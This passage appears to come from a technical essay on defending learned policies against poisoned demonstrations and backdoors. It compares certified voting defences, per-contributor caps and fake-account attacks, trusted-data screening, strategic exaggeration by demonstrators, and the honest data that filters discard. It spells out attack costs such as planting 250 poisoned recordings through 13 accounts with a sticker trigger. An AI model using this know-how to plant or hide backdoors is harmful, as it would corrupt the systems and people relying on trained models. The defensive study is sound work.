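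A fairer comparison is the average number of poisoned trajectories that a single action can withstand at similar clean performance. This was 58.7 against 10.1 in Freeway, but only 7.6 against 6.6 in Breakout. The noise also lowers clean reward. In Breakout, the strongest setting reduced it from 385 to 268 for one algorithm and from 389 to 103 for another.

The reward guarantee also covers only average reward, so it does not rule out a backdoor in a policy that keeps all its ordinary reward. Only the guarantees for single actions or phrases apply when a trigger is present.

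| What the certificate covers | Does it apply when a trigger appears? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One action, by voting | Yes, in the state where the vote takes place | Little data for each policy |
| Total reward of one run, by tree search | Only if the run contains the trigger | Cost grows exponentially, no randomness allowed |
| Absence of a harmful phrase, by voting | Yes, for the prompt in question | Many models must run for every word |
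| Average reward, by noise in training | No | Noise lowers ordinary performance |

### Limits per contributor and fake identities

One contributor can upload any number of trajectories, so it may be better to count hostile contributors than hostile trajectories. If all of a driver's trajectories go into the same shard, that driver can change only one vote. With 50 drivers who supply 20 trajectories each and one shard per driver, a vote of 38 to 12 withstands 12 hostile drivers, who together supply 240 trajectories, or 24% of the data. These drivers can add recordings or replace their old ones without affecting more votes, because their data always stay in the same shard. However, each policy then learns from only one person, including that person's bad habits.

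A simpler measure is to cap the number of recordings per person, which prevents one bad driver from supplying 200 of 1,000 recordings. But if a backdoor requires a fixed number of recordings, the cap doesn't become more effective as the dataset grows. An attacker who needs 250 recordings and can upload 20 per account needs 13 accounts, whether there are a thousand honest contributors or a million.

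Both measures therefore depend on how hard it is to create a fake identity. If an account requires only an email address, one person can easily create 13. Checking identity documents or paying only contributors whom someone has met in person makes this harder, but it also excludes honest people who can't or won't identify themselves. For text from the web, it's often unclear what counts as one contributor, because a website can have thousands of authors and one author can run many websites.

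### What trusted demonstrations can and can't do

A trusted reference set is of little use for testing whether a policy has a backdoor. If the trigger doesn't appear in the trusted demonstrations, a policy with a backdoor matches them as well as a clean one does.

The trusted set is more useful for screening the data. Density-ratio weighting, for example, can give less weight to recordings with yellow stickers, because no trusted recording contains one. But it can also down-weight or discard harmless recordings, such as those with snow, if the trusted set has no similar examples.

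Training on trusted data is another option, and its timing may matter. When Souly and colleagues trained on clean data after the poisoned data, the backdoor slowly faded, but when Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data, the backdoor grew stronger. These results are a reason to test both approaches, though they don't prove that training on trusted data last is safer, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

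### Demonstrators who exaggerate

Some contributors want to steer the learner toward behavior that suits them rather than sabotage it. Suppose 50 drivers record how they pass a school. Thirty of them think the car should drive at 30 km/h, while the other twenty, who are couriers, want it to drive at 50. A policy trained with squared error learns the average, which is 38 km/h if everyone drives at the speed they actually favor. If the couriers instead record themselves driving at 80, the average rises to the 50 km/h they want.

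Filters are unlikely to catch this because the couriers drive smoothly and consistently, and they supply 40% of the data. A noise model doesn't fit either, since their deviations are all in the same direction.

The median speed is 30 km/h in both cases. A courier who already drives faster than the median can't raise it by driving even faster, and driving slower could only lower it. The same reasoning applies to drivers who want a lower speed, so nobody gains by exaggerating. This works if people are choosing a single number and each of them likes a speed less the further it is from their favorite. But when people choose among three or more options and can have any preferences about them, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any deterministic rule is open to manipulation unless one person decides alone or some options can never win.

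The median also does not account for the size of the disagreement. The couriers make up 40% of the drivers, but their preference has no effect on the result. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the learner is supposed to copy. Every model of corruption assumes a clean expert, but here two groups disagree about the right policy. Someone has to settle that disagreement before either group's data can meaningfully be called corrupted. The same problem arises when people compare behaviors to train a reward model, since raters can strategically adjust their answers just as drivers can adjust their speed.

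### Honest people who look like attackers

Suppose a filter removes 95% of planted trajectories and 2% of honest ones. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, ten of them planted, it removes about ten planted trajectories and 20 honest ones. If the dataset grows to a million and the attacker still plants only ten, the filter still removes about ten planted trajectories, but it also removes about 20,000 honest ones.

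These 20,000 will come disproportionately from people who drive differently for good reasons, such as using hand controls or living where the roads are icy for half the year. A car trained without their recordings may do worst in the situations that only these drivers know how to handle.

A filter that ignores context mainly forces the attacker to plant more documents. If it catches 90% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 2,500. That may deter an amateur, and the larger number makes it more likely that someone notices the pattern.

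In some cases, no filter can distinguish poisoned demonstrations from honest ones by their content alone. For example, ten recordings of drivers who don't stop at a stop sign with a yellow sticker may come from an attacker, or from the one town where such a sticker means that the sign is out of use, and the recordings can be identical. Developers then need information from outside the dataset, such as who made the recordings and whether those people know each other. They could also ask a trusted driver from that town about the sign, which would take one question and wouldn't require discarding anyone's data.
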